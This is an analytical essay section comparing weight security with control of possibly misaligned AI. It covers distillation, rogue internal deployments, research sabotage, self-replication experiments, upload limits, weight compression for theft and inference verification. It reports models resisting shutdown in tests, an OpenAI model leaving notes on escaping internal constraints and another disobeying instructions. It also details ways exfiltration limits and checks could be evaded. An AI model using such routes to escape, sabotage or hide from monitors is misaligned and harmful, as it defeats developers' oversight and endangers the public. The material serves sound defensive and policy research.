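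Amodei gave security and alignment as joint reasons for the delay and divided the extra staff among several kinds of safety work. The episode therefore doesn't show Anthropic putting weight security first, though the delay is sometimes described as a security measure, for instance by the Anthropic spokesman whom ynet quotes. It does show that a leading company was willing to give up at least six weeks in an industry where, as Amodei noted, the top American companies are often only a few months apart.

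One of Anthropic's projects also complicates the idea that security can come first. The company is replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, and Claude is helping to write it. This reduces the risk that a spy gets in through a supplier. But if Claude were misaligned, it would be helping to write the software that guards its own weights, and Anthropic would need control methods to check that work. The same concern applies to OpenAI's AI security tools.

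The timetable is also a problem for the view that security should come first in time. The commenter on *The Checklist* wanted extreme security in place when AI begins to speed up progress substantially. Anthropic was already describing early signs of faster research in August 2026, but the target for SL5 is 2028 or 2029. A company that delayed its control work until then would have neither extreme security nor control measures in the meantime. Secure buildings and hardware take a long time to prepare, which is a strong reason to start on them now and rely on control measures, which are largely software and staff, until they are ready.

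### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can acquire many of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, through a method known as distillation. The rival sends the model many requests and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Weight security does not prevent this, because the developer sells those answers and any upload limit on the machines that hold the weights must let them through.

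Amodei argues, in remarks quoted by Hindustan Times, that distillation can't give China models as good as the American ones but can bring it "to within a few months of the US frontier". Distillation needs much less computing power than training from scratch, so it also weakens export controls. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its models names Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese companies accused of copying them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Anthropic has an interest in the accusation because it competes with these companies and favors a ban on large-scale distillation, but nobody disputes that distillation works in principle.

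Anthropic's August report, as ai.rud.is describes it, shows how hard distillation attacks are to block. The company counts an attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and training on them improves a model at high-risk tasks in coding, hacking or biology. Its main defense is to hide the reasoning that would most help train an imitator. Users see a summary of the model's thinking, and a smaller model shortens and rewrites the remarks an agent makes between its actions.

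To test this, Anthropic trained other models on transcripts from actual use. The defenses clearly reduced how much those models improved at coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. By the report's cutoff in July, the defenses covered only one model, Fable 5, and a bug had weakened part of them for a few days after that model's launch. Anthropic judged them "not yet highly robust" against someone trying to get around them.

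Distillation seriously weakens the part of the argument about protecting the lead. If rivals can get within a few months of the leading model by collecting its answers, even perfect weight security protects only those few months. Know-how can leak too, and RAND considers it far harder to contain than weights. multipliercg also notes that most of the leading Chinese models it knows of are openly available. Once such a model can do something dangerous, anyone can use it to do so, and the theft of a similar American model adds little danger.

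Distillation weakens the argument about misalignment less. A model trained on Claude's answers is a new and usually weaker model, and it doesn't necessarily share any hidden aims Claude might have. Someone who steals the weights gets the original model, with all its abilities and aims. A model also can't escape through distillation, because the process creates an imitation elsewhere and leaves the original where it is.

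Distillation is also of little use against models that outsiders can't query. Anthropic's August report describes an unreleased "Model 2", somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, that the company intends to use only internally. A rival can't collect that model's answers through the public product, so it would have to steal the weights or get help from an insider. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts Anthropic's argument that the company would probably contain the harm if a model exfiltrated itself. He sees no reason to presume that the result "would not be quite bad" if Model 2 did so. He also isn't convinced that the company can reliably prevent self-exfiltration by future models.

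Better defenses against distillation would make theft more tempting, as Anthropic acknowledges. Stricter checks on customers have the same effect, because they make it harder to use a model for forbidden purposes as a customer. If a company blocks both distillation and misuse by customers while its weights remain at or below SL3, a capable state has more reason to try stealing the weights, which the company admits it cannot yet prevent.

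## The view that control matters more because a model need not leave

Even if an AI company reached SL5, so that no spy or model could get a copy of its weights out, a misaligned model would still be at work inside the company every day, writing software and running experiments. Some researchers therefore put control first. They argue that such a model has little reason to leave, because most of what it could want, including computing power, is already inside the company. The podcaster Robert Wiblin (2026) compares this to the bank robber Willie Sutton, who reportedly said he robbed banks because that was where the money was.

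In early 2026, Anthropic considered eight ways its model Claude Opus 4.6 might do serious damage through sabotage. Only one, self-exfiltration, required the weights to leave the company. The others included unauthorized copies inside the company, hidden flaws in code, tampering with the training data of later models, and interference with decisions in governments that use the model. The eight routes are not equally likely, but keeping the weights inside the company would not by itself block the other seven.

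### Unauthorized copies inside the company

The central claim comes from Redwood Research's post on rogue deployments, where Shlegeris wrote that rogue internal deployments might be much harder to prevent than self-exfiltration, but easier to shut down.

Rogue internal deployments may be harder to prevent than self-exfiltration, because a model that leaves has to send terabytes of data out of the datacenter, which a company might spot easily or stop with an upload limit. A model that stays doesn't have to send its weights anywhere. It only has to run weights already in the datacenter on chips already there, as the company's own programs do all day. Shlegeris thought that if agents had full access to the weights and plenty of computing power, a simple monitoring scheme could not confidently rule out a rogue internal deployment. Such a deployment might use only the computing power meant for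 one approved job, or take over most of a datacenter.

A model that stays in the company's datacenter should be easier to shut down than one that has escaped, because the company knows where the datacenter is. It can turn off the whole site or, in an extreme case, destroy it. Shlegeris considered this reliable but expensive.

Shlegeris was less sure how serious the problem would be in practice, since that depends on how much of the agents' research requires direct access to the weights. If a lot of it does, he thought rogue internal deployments were probably a big problem. A company can therefore reduce the danger by organizing the work so that less of it requires that access. He didn't know how much it would cost to monitor all internal use closely enough to deal with the remaining danger.

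In 2024, he wrote that rogue internal deployment "might be a bigger problem" than the external kind. In a later comment on his own post, he called it probably more important to think about than self-exfiltration. He also thought people had underrated the point when he first made it. The later claim covers only the risk from possibly misaligned agents that a company uses internally. It doesn't cover spies, who usually want their own copy of the model.

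A rogue deployment is no longer a remote possibility. METR judged that in February and March 2026, agents at four leading companies could plausibly have started a small one.

### Stolen credentials instead of stolen weights

A model could also keep working outside its developer's supervision if its agent loop moved to an outside computer while its weights stayed where they were. With a stolen access key, the loop could send requests to the developer's inference server as a paying customer does, and the model would run on the developer's chips. An upload limit would hardly hinder this, because a million words of text take up about six megabytes, while a terabyte of weights is more than 150,000 times as large.

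The nearest real case is the April 2026 incident, in which people rather than a model gained access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that the contractors used an improperly obtained access key, and that Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. Although weight security had not failed, people outside the company could use Mythos Preview, one of its best models, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests.

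Stolen credentials are still less useful than stolen weights, because the developer can cut off access once it notices, as Anthropic did. Someone using stolen credentials also can't retrain the model to remove its refusals, and every request passes through servers where the developer can record it. But a misaligned model already has its own aims, so it would not need retraining and would mainly need time before somebody noticed.

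### Sabotage with every safeguard running

A misaligned model could also do harm by deliberately doing its assigned research badly, which requires no unauthorized copy, stolen key or other rogue deployment. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how a model might change a few numbers, hide an inconvenient result or point researchers in the wrong direction. The article compares this to the tobacco industry's decades of misleading studies about smoking and cancer. Such sabotage is hard to catch because nobody yet knows the right answer to a research question, so a false result can look like research that didn't work out.

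Models have growing opportunities to do harm without leaving, and not only at Anthropic, where Claude already writes most of the code. According to Transformer, OpenAI disclosed that the share of its computing power used to write code internally had risen a hundredfold within six months. Transformer also cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI model had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how agents could free themselves from the company's internal constraints. Such notes could affect later work even if the model that wrote them did nothing else wrong.

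A commenter on Shlegeris's post described how this could end in catastrophe. In the scenario, a misaligned model works on its successor's safety training and plants a flaw in it. The company tests the successor, wrongly concludes that its aims are good and relaxes its control measures. The successor then causes the catastrophe while running where the company put it, without any weights leaving or any rogue deployment beginning. The first model needs to take only a few actions, because the successor does the rest under weaker controls. The commenter acknowledged that planting such a flaw might be very hard, but saw no general reason why it must be.

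Sabotage is the clearest case in which weight security doesn't help. It is also a difficult case for control, because a monitor looking for suspicious actions may find none. The company would have to repeat important experiments independently, or give the model research problems with known answers and compare the results. Both take time, and neither fully covers questions that nobody has answered. So the possibility of sabotage shows that a company with secure weights still needs control, but not that today's control methods are good enough.

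### The case for keeping the failure in one place

The best reply starts from the second half of Shlegeris's claim. If control fails while the weights are still inside the company, every copy of the misaligned model is in a datacenter that the company can find and shut down. Ladish made this point about the models of spring 2026 in his interview with The Cognitive Revolution. Some of them resisted shutdown in his group's tests, but he saw no threat of losing control of them, because a company like OpenAI could still cut the power in its datacenter.

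METR's findings support him, at least for that period. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) quotes METR's conclusion that agents could not have hidden a sizable rogue deployment from an active investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR had also placed a researcher, David Rein, inside Anthropic to consider what a malicious Claude could do there. According to Wiblin, Rein expected such a model to be caught within days, or weeks at most, if it tried to achieve anything substantial, and the company could then find and undo most of what it had done. But these judgments are nine months old, and METR expected them to become outdated quickly.

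A power switch is only useful if the people who control it know they need to use it, and they may never detect sabotage. Turning off a datacenter also cuts off paying customers and stops research, so executives with thin evidence may prefer to wait. Companies do sometimes act, however. Transformer reports that OpenAI withdrew an unreleased model from internal use after it posted test results publicly against instructions, then resumed using it once the company had improved its safeguards. That model wasn't hiding or resisting, so the episode is better evidence that a company will use the switch than that the switch would work against a model determined to resist.

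Under California's SB 53, one science adviser at the state's emergency services office reviews the reports that companies file on internal use. According to Transformer, even the governor could not compel a company to respond to an alarming report. The switch would also be useless against the people who control it. Shlegeris lists senior leaders in a power struggle among those who might start a rogue internal deployment, and those leaders could be the ones who decide whether to shut it down.

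Securing a model's weights preserves the ability to stop further harm, but it does not contain everything an agent does. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company without any sign that their weights had been exfiltrated.

That ability largely disappears once a copy is outside, as Leike argued in 2023. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, considers it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a group of computers that no authority monitors. If only a few people had the weights, the authorities might stop the weights from spreading further, but verifying that nobody had made another copy would be extremely difficult. If the model could also find new computers and copy itself to them, shutting it down might be harder still. How much it matters to keep the weights inside therefore depends on whether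 an escaped copy could really keep running beyond the authorities' reach.

### How well models can copy themselves

RepliBench, which AISI published in 2025, was the first broad attempt to measure this. It divided replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting weights out, setting up a copy on new computers, and keeping it running for long periods. The institute tested five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 groups. It found no credible threat of self-replication at the time, but the models succeeded at many components and were improving quickly. In 15 of the 20 groups, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. However, the tasks were separate, so no model had to carry out the whole process in sequence.

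*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting rogue AI from outside, summarizes a later benchmark called SOCK, in which models managed some of the simpler parts of replication, including getting weights past basic security.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports the Palisade tests that Ladish described in his interview, which combined the steps in a single run. Each run used two machines, one running an agent and the other a deliberately insecure web application. The agent had to take over the second machine, copy a model's weights and agent software to it, and start the model. The run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

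The open models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models could not, because their weights stay on their developers' servers. They instead copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open Chinese model. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Weights it copied | Working copies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 2 of 36 runs (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 6 of 37 (16%) |
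| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |

Refusals were common for some models. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so its success rate across all runs was about 15 percent.

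For several models, breaking in was easier than getting the copy to work. Claude Opus 4.5 took full control of the second machine in all 37 of its runs, but produced only six working copies. Its successor, released three months later, had largely overcome this problem.

Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could make further copies. In one demonstration, they started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single instruction. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. In repeated tests with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19 percent for the first copy to 9 percent for the second and 6 percent for the third.

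The researchers made the break-ins easy. Each target had one simple flaw, no intrusion detection and suitable chips, and the agent knew which machine to attack. The 81 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it could install a model whose weights it already had.

A month later, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested an AI worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine and uses a language model to plan each attack. They released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 servers, office computers and smart devices with common security flaws. After seven days, it had spread to an average of 20.4 machines. It also read published security warnings and used them to exploit three flaws that became public after its model was trained.

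The worm installed the model only on captured machines with powerful chips, and weaker machines sent their questions to those copies. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) considers the experiment better evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can operate in secret. The researchers deliberately left out anything that would help it hide. Ordinary measures such as patching flaws, dividing up networks and isolating infected machines would still interrupt its spread.

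The newest result comes from Anthropic. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, asked whether small models could spread across cheap household electronics. In one test, the open model GLM-5.2 had to spread a smaller model across eight simulated Android devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the fifth, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Zhou and Freeman predicted that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer, small enough to run on a single good chip, would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

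The software executive Gregory Kurtzer objected that the experiment involved no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). He is right that the experiment had important limits. The devices required no login, so there was nothing to break into, and Anthropic called the result an upper bound on success in the real world. GLM-5.2 was also too large for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and directed the copying of a different, much weaker model. But the test showed that a model can get another model running on a series of machines without human help, the step at which Claude Opus 4.5 had most often failed.

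Outside experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using agents like those in Palisade's study than about models acting on their own. Weight security can't prevent criminals from using models that are free to download. For a leading company's unreleased model, the questions are what its greater abilities would add and whether it could find computers to run on.

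### What an escaped copy would need

A copy would first need computing power. The largest Qwen model in Palisade's tests takes up about 119 gigabytes and runs on two H100 chips, which together cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. A single copy with one terabyte of weights would need at least 13 H100s, which would cost $285,000 to $455,000 a year to rent at the same prices. Compression might reduce the cost, and Air and colleagues note that an escaped model could move its work to a smaller model. They think the main obstacle for any replicating agent is finding servers that have suitable chips, are reachable from the internet and are poorly enough defended to take over.

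Household devices are easier to find but very slow. Zhou and Freeman split a model of 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. At the speed they measured, the model would take almost an hour to write 1,000 words. Criminals once hijacked more than two million devices, mostly boxes of this kind, in a network called Kimwolf. 华尔街见闻 reports Anthropic's estimate that this many devices would provide about as much computing power as 40 H100s. Forty H100s in one datacenter have enough memory for three copies of a one-terabyte model. A swarm of TV boxes might be very hard to eliminate, but it would be poorly suited to running a leading model.

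The copy could rent its chips if it had money. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that an AI able to acquire cryptocurrency can acquire almost any resource, because cryptocurrency is so easy to exchange for goods and services. Earning the money is harder. According to Wiblin, testers gave Claude Opus 4.7 $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible, and it made nothing in any of four runs. The $5,000 itself would have paid for less than a week on 13 H100s, even at the lower price. A newer model, or one willing to steal, might do better.

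A model that steals computing power doesn't have to pay for it, but has more need to hide, because the owners will try to remove it. The evidence on whether it could stay hidden is mixed. In Palisade's tests, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. But anyone who looks can see a large transfer of data or a sudden load on expensive chips, although both are routine at AI companies. No test described here measured whether a copy could stay hidden for months while people searched for it. METR's findings inside the companies suggest that the agents of early 2026 would have been bad at hiding, since they made obvious mistakes when they tried to avoid attention.

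Defenders also have some experience with programs that cannot be shut down from a single point. One internet provider quarantined customers whose devices belonged to Mirai, an earlier network of hijacked devices. Within 14 days, 92 percent of those infections were gone, compared with 74 percent among customers who received no notice. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) takes these figures from Anthropic's study. Unlike Mirai, a replicating model could try to find a different way back into the cleaned devices on its own.

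For now, these obstacles are greatest for the largest models, whose escape would also be the most dangerous. If those models stay inside the company, they can find computing power easily, and their main problem is to avoid being noticed. That supports Shlegeris's order of priorities for a misaligned model today. The support would weaken if leading models could run on a few stolen chips, because the developer's power switch would then have to protect against a much more capable escaped model.

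## Whether the weights can be kept from leaving

A leading model's weights take up terabytes, and they must be copied to another location before the model can run there. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, points out that if a datacenter has perfect physical security, the weights can leave only through its internet connection. An inference server sends out mostly text, which is tiny by comparison. An upload limit takes advantage of this difference, whether a person or the model itself is trying to steal the weights.

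### Greenblatt's proposal

Ryan Greenblatt described such a limit in February 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Emails and source code, which hackers often steal, are small enough to go unnoticed in ordinary traffic, but weights aren't. In the strongest version of his proposal, a company caps the total data its inference servers send out over the whole time it uses a model, and sets the cap below the size of the weights. Even an attacker with complete control of those servers couldn't get a full copy out over the network. Greenblatt thought such a cap would be relatively simple to enforce, since the equipment only has to count data, not recognize an attack.

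This works only if a model's total output over its lifetime is smaller than its weights. Greenblatt thought that might be true of a company's best model, for an economic reason. A common training recipe at the time used about 20 tokens of text (words or parts of words) per weight. A developer that expected a model to generate far more text than it was trained on would probably do better to spend more on training a better model. He concluded that the total output was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude larger than the weights, and might be about the same size.

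Even a tenfold excess would defeat the strongest version, so he looked for ways to send less. Customers' input never has to go back out, and much of an agent's intermediate reasoning can stay inside. The company can also compress the answers using a weaker model whose loss it could accept. Copies of the weaker model on both sides of the barrier predict what the stronger model will write, so the servers need to send only enough data to correct the predictions.

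Greenblatt imagined a GPT-6 with 100 terabytes of weights that writes a short book for every person on Earth, about 800 trillion tokens. At 0.1 bits per token, which he called optimistic, the books would compress to 10 terabytes, a tenth the size of the weights. The result depends almost entirely on the compression, since at one bit per token the books would take up as much space as the weights. A small experiment that Fabien Roger ran for the post got below one bit per token, but 0.1 looked unlikely without further measures.

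Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 25 percent that upload limits could fairly cheaply leave physical intrusion as the only way to steal the weights, and a 60 percent chance that they would be a useful defense even without such a strong guarantee. He added that he was not a security expert and that much depended on usage figures that only the AI companies have.

### How long a theft would take

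The time a thief needs follows from a short formula:

days needed = size of the weights ÷ (data sent per day × share of it the thief can use)

Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, each token takes up two bytes, and the thief can use everything the servers send. A service that writes one billion tokens a day sends two gigabytes a day, so stealing the weights takes 500 days, or 50 if the thief first compresses them tenfold. A service that writes one trillion tokens a day sends two terabytes a day, so stealing even the uncompressed weights takes half a day.

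The largest services are much closer to a trillion than to a billion. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), Roy Rinberg estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about the same size. If so, a cap on total traffic would delay a thief by about one day. A commenter estimated one to ten terabytes of text per datacenter per day, and one to ten terabytes of weights. These figures are all rough guesses from public information, but by both estimates a big service sends out roughly the size of its weights every day or so.

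A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* had raised this difficulty in 2024. The commenter calculated that if each user session leaked 128 bytes, stealing a 0.64-terabyte model would take 550 months at ten million sessions a month, but only 5.5 months at a billion. Someone replied that the method assumes the total output is comparable in size to the weights. This is no longer true of the most heavily used models.

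Upload limits may work best for models that a company keeps for its own staff, which are often the ones it most needs to protect. Rinberg surveyed about 20 colleagues in AI safety on how much they used AI models, and estimated that the models sent them about five gigabytes a week in total. At that rate, sending out a terabyte would take almost four years. At a company with 2,000 equally heavy users, it would take two weeks. Greenblatt suggested that researchers could instead work on computers in a neighboring datacenter with its own upload limit, since much of what they produce never needs to leave that datacenter.

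For a public service, a cap on total traffic has a further weakness: it has to leave room for busy periods, and a thief can use that room. A commenter on Rinberg's post suggested that somebody would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours, and somebody surely would, so a thief can't use all the capacity. But if the service with a trillion tokens a day sets its cap 20 percent above normal traffic, a thief who uses only the spare room can take a terabyte in two and a half days, while every customer still gets an answer.

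Limits on individual servers help with this. Suppose that 1,000 servers, each with its own copy of the weights, share the trillion tokens equally, and that the company caps each one at 20 percent above its normal traffic. A thief who controls one server now needs more than 400 days to get the weights out, even if that server sends nothing else. A thief who controls all 1,000 can divide the work among them and again finish in two and a half days, without disrupting service to customers. Limits per server are therefore a strong defense against an attacker who controls a few machines, but against one who controls the whole service, the company also needs to check what the servers are sending.

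### What the companies say they do

Anthropic has given the clearest public account of an upload limit. In May 2025, it announced in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had introduced upload limits, which it calls "preliminary egress bandwidth controls". Security systems can block traffic that looks unusual. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out unnoticed, even after seriously compromising Anthropic's other systems. It also reported that setting the limits had the side benefit of forcing it to find out what data was leaving its systems and how.

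In a longer report on the same safeguards, Anthropic called the limits experimental, although most of its other new measures followed established practice. It thought it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection, and saw the limits as preparation for that.

Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that the same limits would make it harder for Claude Opus 4.6 to exfiltrate its weights and more likely that someone would catch it, such as an employee who noticed a job using unusually high bandwidth. But Anthropic rated weight security only a "weak" reason to expect that self-exfiltration would not lead to catastrophe. It rated three other reasons "moderate": its monitoring of the model's actions, the lack of evidence that the model had hidden goals that would lead it to try, and the limited harm the model could do if it escaped.

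Anthropic has not said how much data its limits let through. In its August report, it blacked out the caveats to some measures, which may include these limits.

OpenAI's public statements are vaguer. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the company's framework includes "sandboxed execution with restricted data egress". In August 2026, OpenAI said it was tightening sandboxes, network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Both statements could include a cap on what leaves the servers that hold the weights, or could mean only that sandboxed code can't contact the outside world freely.

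### Compression helps both sides

A company that compresses its answers before they leave the datacenter can lower the cap without turning customers away. Rinberg's post describes several ways to do this and estimates how long stealing the weights would take with each, assuming a terabyte of weights and a terabyte of text a day. Without compression, the theft would take one day. Compression with a general-purpose language model extends that to about five days, and versions of that model specialized in particular subjects extend it to ten. If the strong model also rewrites its answers as briefly as possible, the theft would take about 20 days, though Rinberg measured this only on mathematics and coding problems.

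The most extreme method would give 250 days. A weak model drafts an answer and sends the strong model ten yes-or-no questions about it, so the strong model's replies total only ten bits. In tests with two Claude models, the method closed 23 to 72 percent of the gap between the weak and the strong model on easier problems, and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. Rinberg does not consider the method ready for use because it often fails to produce the strong model's answer.

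Companies routinely compress weights up to fourfold to make their models cheaper to run, but the compressed model has to work straight away. A thief can compress the weights more heavily, accept a badly damaged copy, and repair it with further training after the theft. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how much smaller the weights could become if they could be repaired this way. They used two small open models and measured their remaining ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects on which guessing earns about 25 percent.

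| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | – | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | – | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5% |

The smaller model lost almost nothing at 1.15 bits per weight, which the study reports as 16-fold compression but is closer to 14-fold. The larger model lost about half of its advantage over guessing at only 11-fold compression. But it got only a twentieth as much repair training, so it is unclear whether larger models are harder to shrink or this one needed more of that training.

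Brown and colleagues report compression of 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs". The upper end is much less certain than the lower. It rests on an experiment with a larger model, Llama-3-70B, whose weights still closely matched the originals after 160-fold compression, but the researchers lacked the computing resources to test fully what that model could still do. They also did not test a leading model, or check whether skills such as hacking survive compression as well as exam knowledge does.

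Brown and colleagues also estimated how compression would change the time needed for a theft. They assumed a model with 1.8 trillion weights, or 3.6 terabytes, and a service with 100 million daily users. The attacker controls 0.2 percent of the accounts and can use a tenth of the data they receive. Compression makes the weights 32 times smaller, a level that the study itself calls extreme. Working through these assumptions gives the following times:

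| What the average user receives | Full weights | Compressed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 16 years | 6 months |
| Text and images | 4 months | 4 days |
| Text, images and voice | 6 days | 4 hours |
| Text, images, voice and video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

The study's summary, that compression cuts the time "from months to days", fits a service that sends text and images. What the servers send matters even more than compression, so a company can benefit from physically separating the servers that hold the language model's weights from those that produce images, voice and video. Brown and colleagues suggest capping the traffic between the two groups, so that the language model's servers never need to send much more than text.

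Their estimates also assume that the company has only a 0.1 percent chance of noticing the theft on any given day. At that rate, an attacker would complete the six-month theft unnoticed about 83 percent of the time. If the chance were 5 percent a day, the same theft would succeed less than once in 10,000 attempts, but a four-day theft would still succeed more than 80 percent of the time. Upload limits and monitoring therefore depend on each other, because monitoring needs time to catch a theft and the time that upload limits add is of little use without monitoring.

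The study tested three defenses that change the weights themselves. Retraining a model to resist compression made its weights only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. Regularly rearranging the weights, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together, was easy to undo for one part of a model, though recovering a whole model looked much harder. Brown and colleagues were most impressed by a hidden watermark that records where and when a copy existed. It was easy to add and survived ordinary retraining, but they didn't test whether someone could deliberately remove it. A watermark doesn't prevent theft, and the owner can read it only after getting hold of the stolen copy, which a state keeping the copy secret wouldn't allow.

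### Checking that the answers are genuine

A company can also check whether the text leaving its servers is what its model would have written. In 2024, Karvonen proposed having a language model flag text it rates as improbable, because raw data doesn't look much like ordinary language. This takes little compute, but a capable attacker could disguise the data well enough to pass the check.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter check in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. A program picks each of a model's tokens using random numbers, which it calculates from a starting value called a seed. Another computer with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore produce almost exactly the same text. The company records every prompt, answer and seed, and an isolated verification server regenerates a random sample of the answers. If an attacker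 has altered the recorded answers to carry hidden data, they won't match the regenerated ones.

The match is never perfect, because tiny rounding differences between calculations sometimes change which token is chosen. In the experiments, this left the next token uncertain about 2 percent of the time. An attacker who wants to avoid detection has to stay within this natural variation, choosing only tokens the check accepts. When it accepts only one, the attacker can't transmit anything. A choice between two accepted tokens can carry one bit, compared with almost 17 for a free choice among 100,000. Adding up these limits over a whole answer gives the most data that could be hidden in it without detection, whatever method the attacker uses.

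Rinberg and colleagues tested the check on four open models with 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker could use less than 0.5 percent of the text's capacity, with a false alarm rate of about 0.01 percent. They calculate that this slows a theft more than 200-fold, so stealing one terabyte would take over 200 days instead of about one. They expect a real theft to take even longer, because an attacker is unlikely to reach that limit.

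The check scores individual tokens, so even with a false alarm rate of 0.01 percent, a large service that checked all of its trillion tokens a day would get 100 million false alarms daily. The company would have to check a sample instead and look for patterns, such as many suspicious tokens from the same account or machine. Rinberg and colleagues leave the choice of patterns to each company's security team, because the right choice depends on how the attacker spreads out the theft. The computing required should be less of a problem, since a model can check a finished text several times faster than it can write one.

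The results of the two studies can be combined with the earlier example of one terabyte of weights and a trillion tokens a day:

| Defense | Full weights | Weights 16 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Cap at the level of normal traffic | 12 hours | 45 minutes |
| The company compresses its text tenfold and lowers the cap to match | 5 days | 8 hours |
| Cap at normal traffic, with checks that leave the thief 0.5 percent | 100 days | 6 days |

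Six days would be too short for many companies to detect an intrusion, since Air and colleagues cite a median detection time of ten days. But six days is a worst case, in which the attacker controls all the inference servers and reaches the theoretical ceiling. Rinberg and colleagues present their check mainly as a way to get from SL3 to SL4, the step that OpenAI and Anthropic have yet to take.

The study's calculation also assumes that the attacker can control the inference server and all the messages it sends, but not the verification server or the records, and can't predict which answers the company will check. It assumes that no answer can leave without a matching request, that there is no physical theft, and that nothing leaks by any route other than the text.

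The check's most important limit for self-exfiltration, given in a footnote, is that it detects a server that has tampered with the model's answers but not a model that reveals its own weights as part of its intended behavior. If the model itself had produced the suspicious text, the verification server would produce it too and find nothing wrong. A model can't recite its weights in a chat because it can't see the file that contains them, but an agent with permission to read that file could reveal them. For such an agent, a company would have to rely on access rules and on monitoring what the agent does. An upload limit doesn't have this gap, since it counts the data whether the model or the server chose the words.

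### What these defenses leave open

Physical theft gets around both defenses, because a few terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive. Greenblatt imagined a datacenter with thick concrete walls, a single entrance and metal shielding against radio signals. Staff would work in groups of five who watch one another, and guards would search everyone on the way out. He admitted this would not stop every attack, but thought forcing attackers to come in person would help a lot. It would especially hinder a misaligned model, which would need a human accomplice.

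Side channels carry information outside the content of messages, for instance in their timing. Rinberg and colleagues assume there are none. Greenblatt expected that a company could keep leaks through side channels negligible, but perhaps only if the attacker hadn't also taken over the computers that operate the cable.

Weights are also stored outside inference servers, such as in backups and on the machines that train the model. Traffic is less predictable there, and companies have good reasons to move whole copies, such as opening a new datacenter. Every such transfer needs an exception to the upload limit. In its 2025 report, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls among its next steps. It also offers Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Under the report, partners must have equivalent security, but its examples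 do not include upload limits.

An attacker who controls the limiter can raise the limit. If the limit is a setting in ordinary network software, anyone with administrator rights may be able to change it. The Astra models gained such rights over part of a hardened network in every completed run of AISI's test. Greenblatt proposed measuring the traffic with several independent devices, some built from entirely different hardware. The devices could be very simple, with no internet connection and only a display for staff to read. He also wanted cables that physically can't move the weights quickly, so that some protection would remain even if an attacker took over every computer in the building.

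## Which other defenses stop both a human thief and the model

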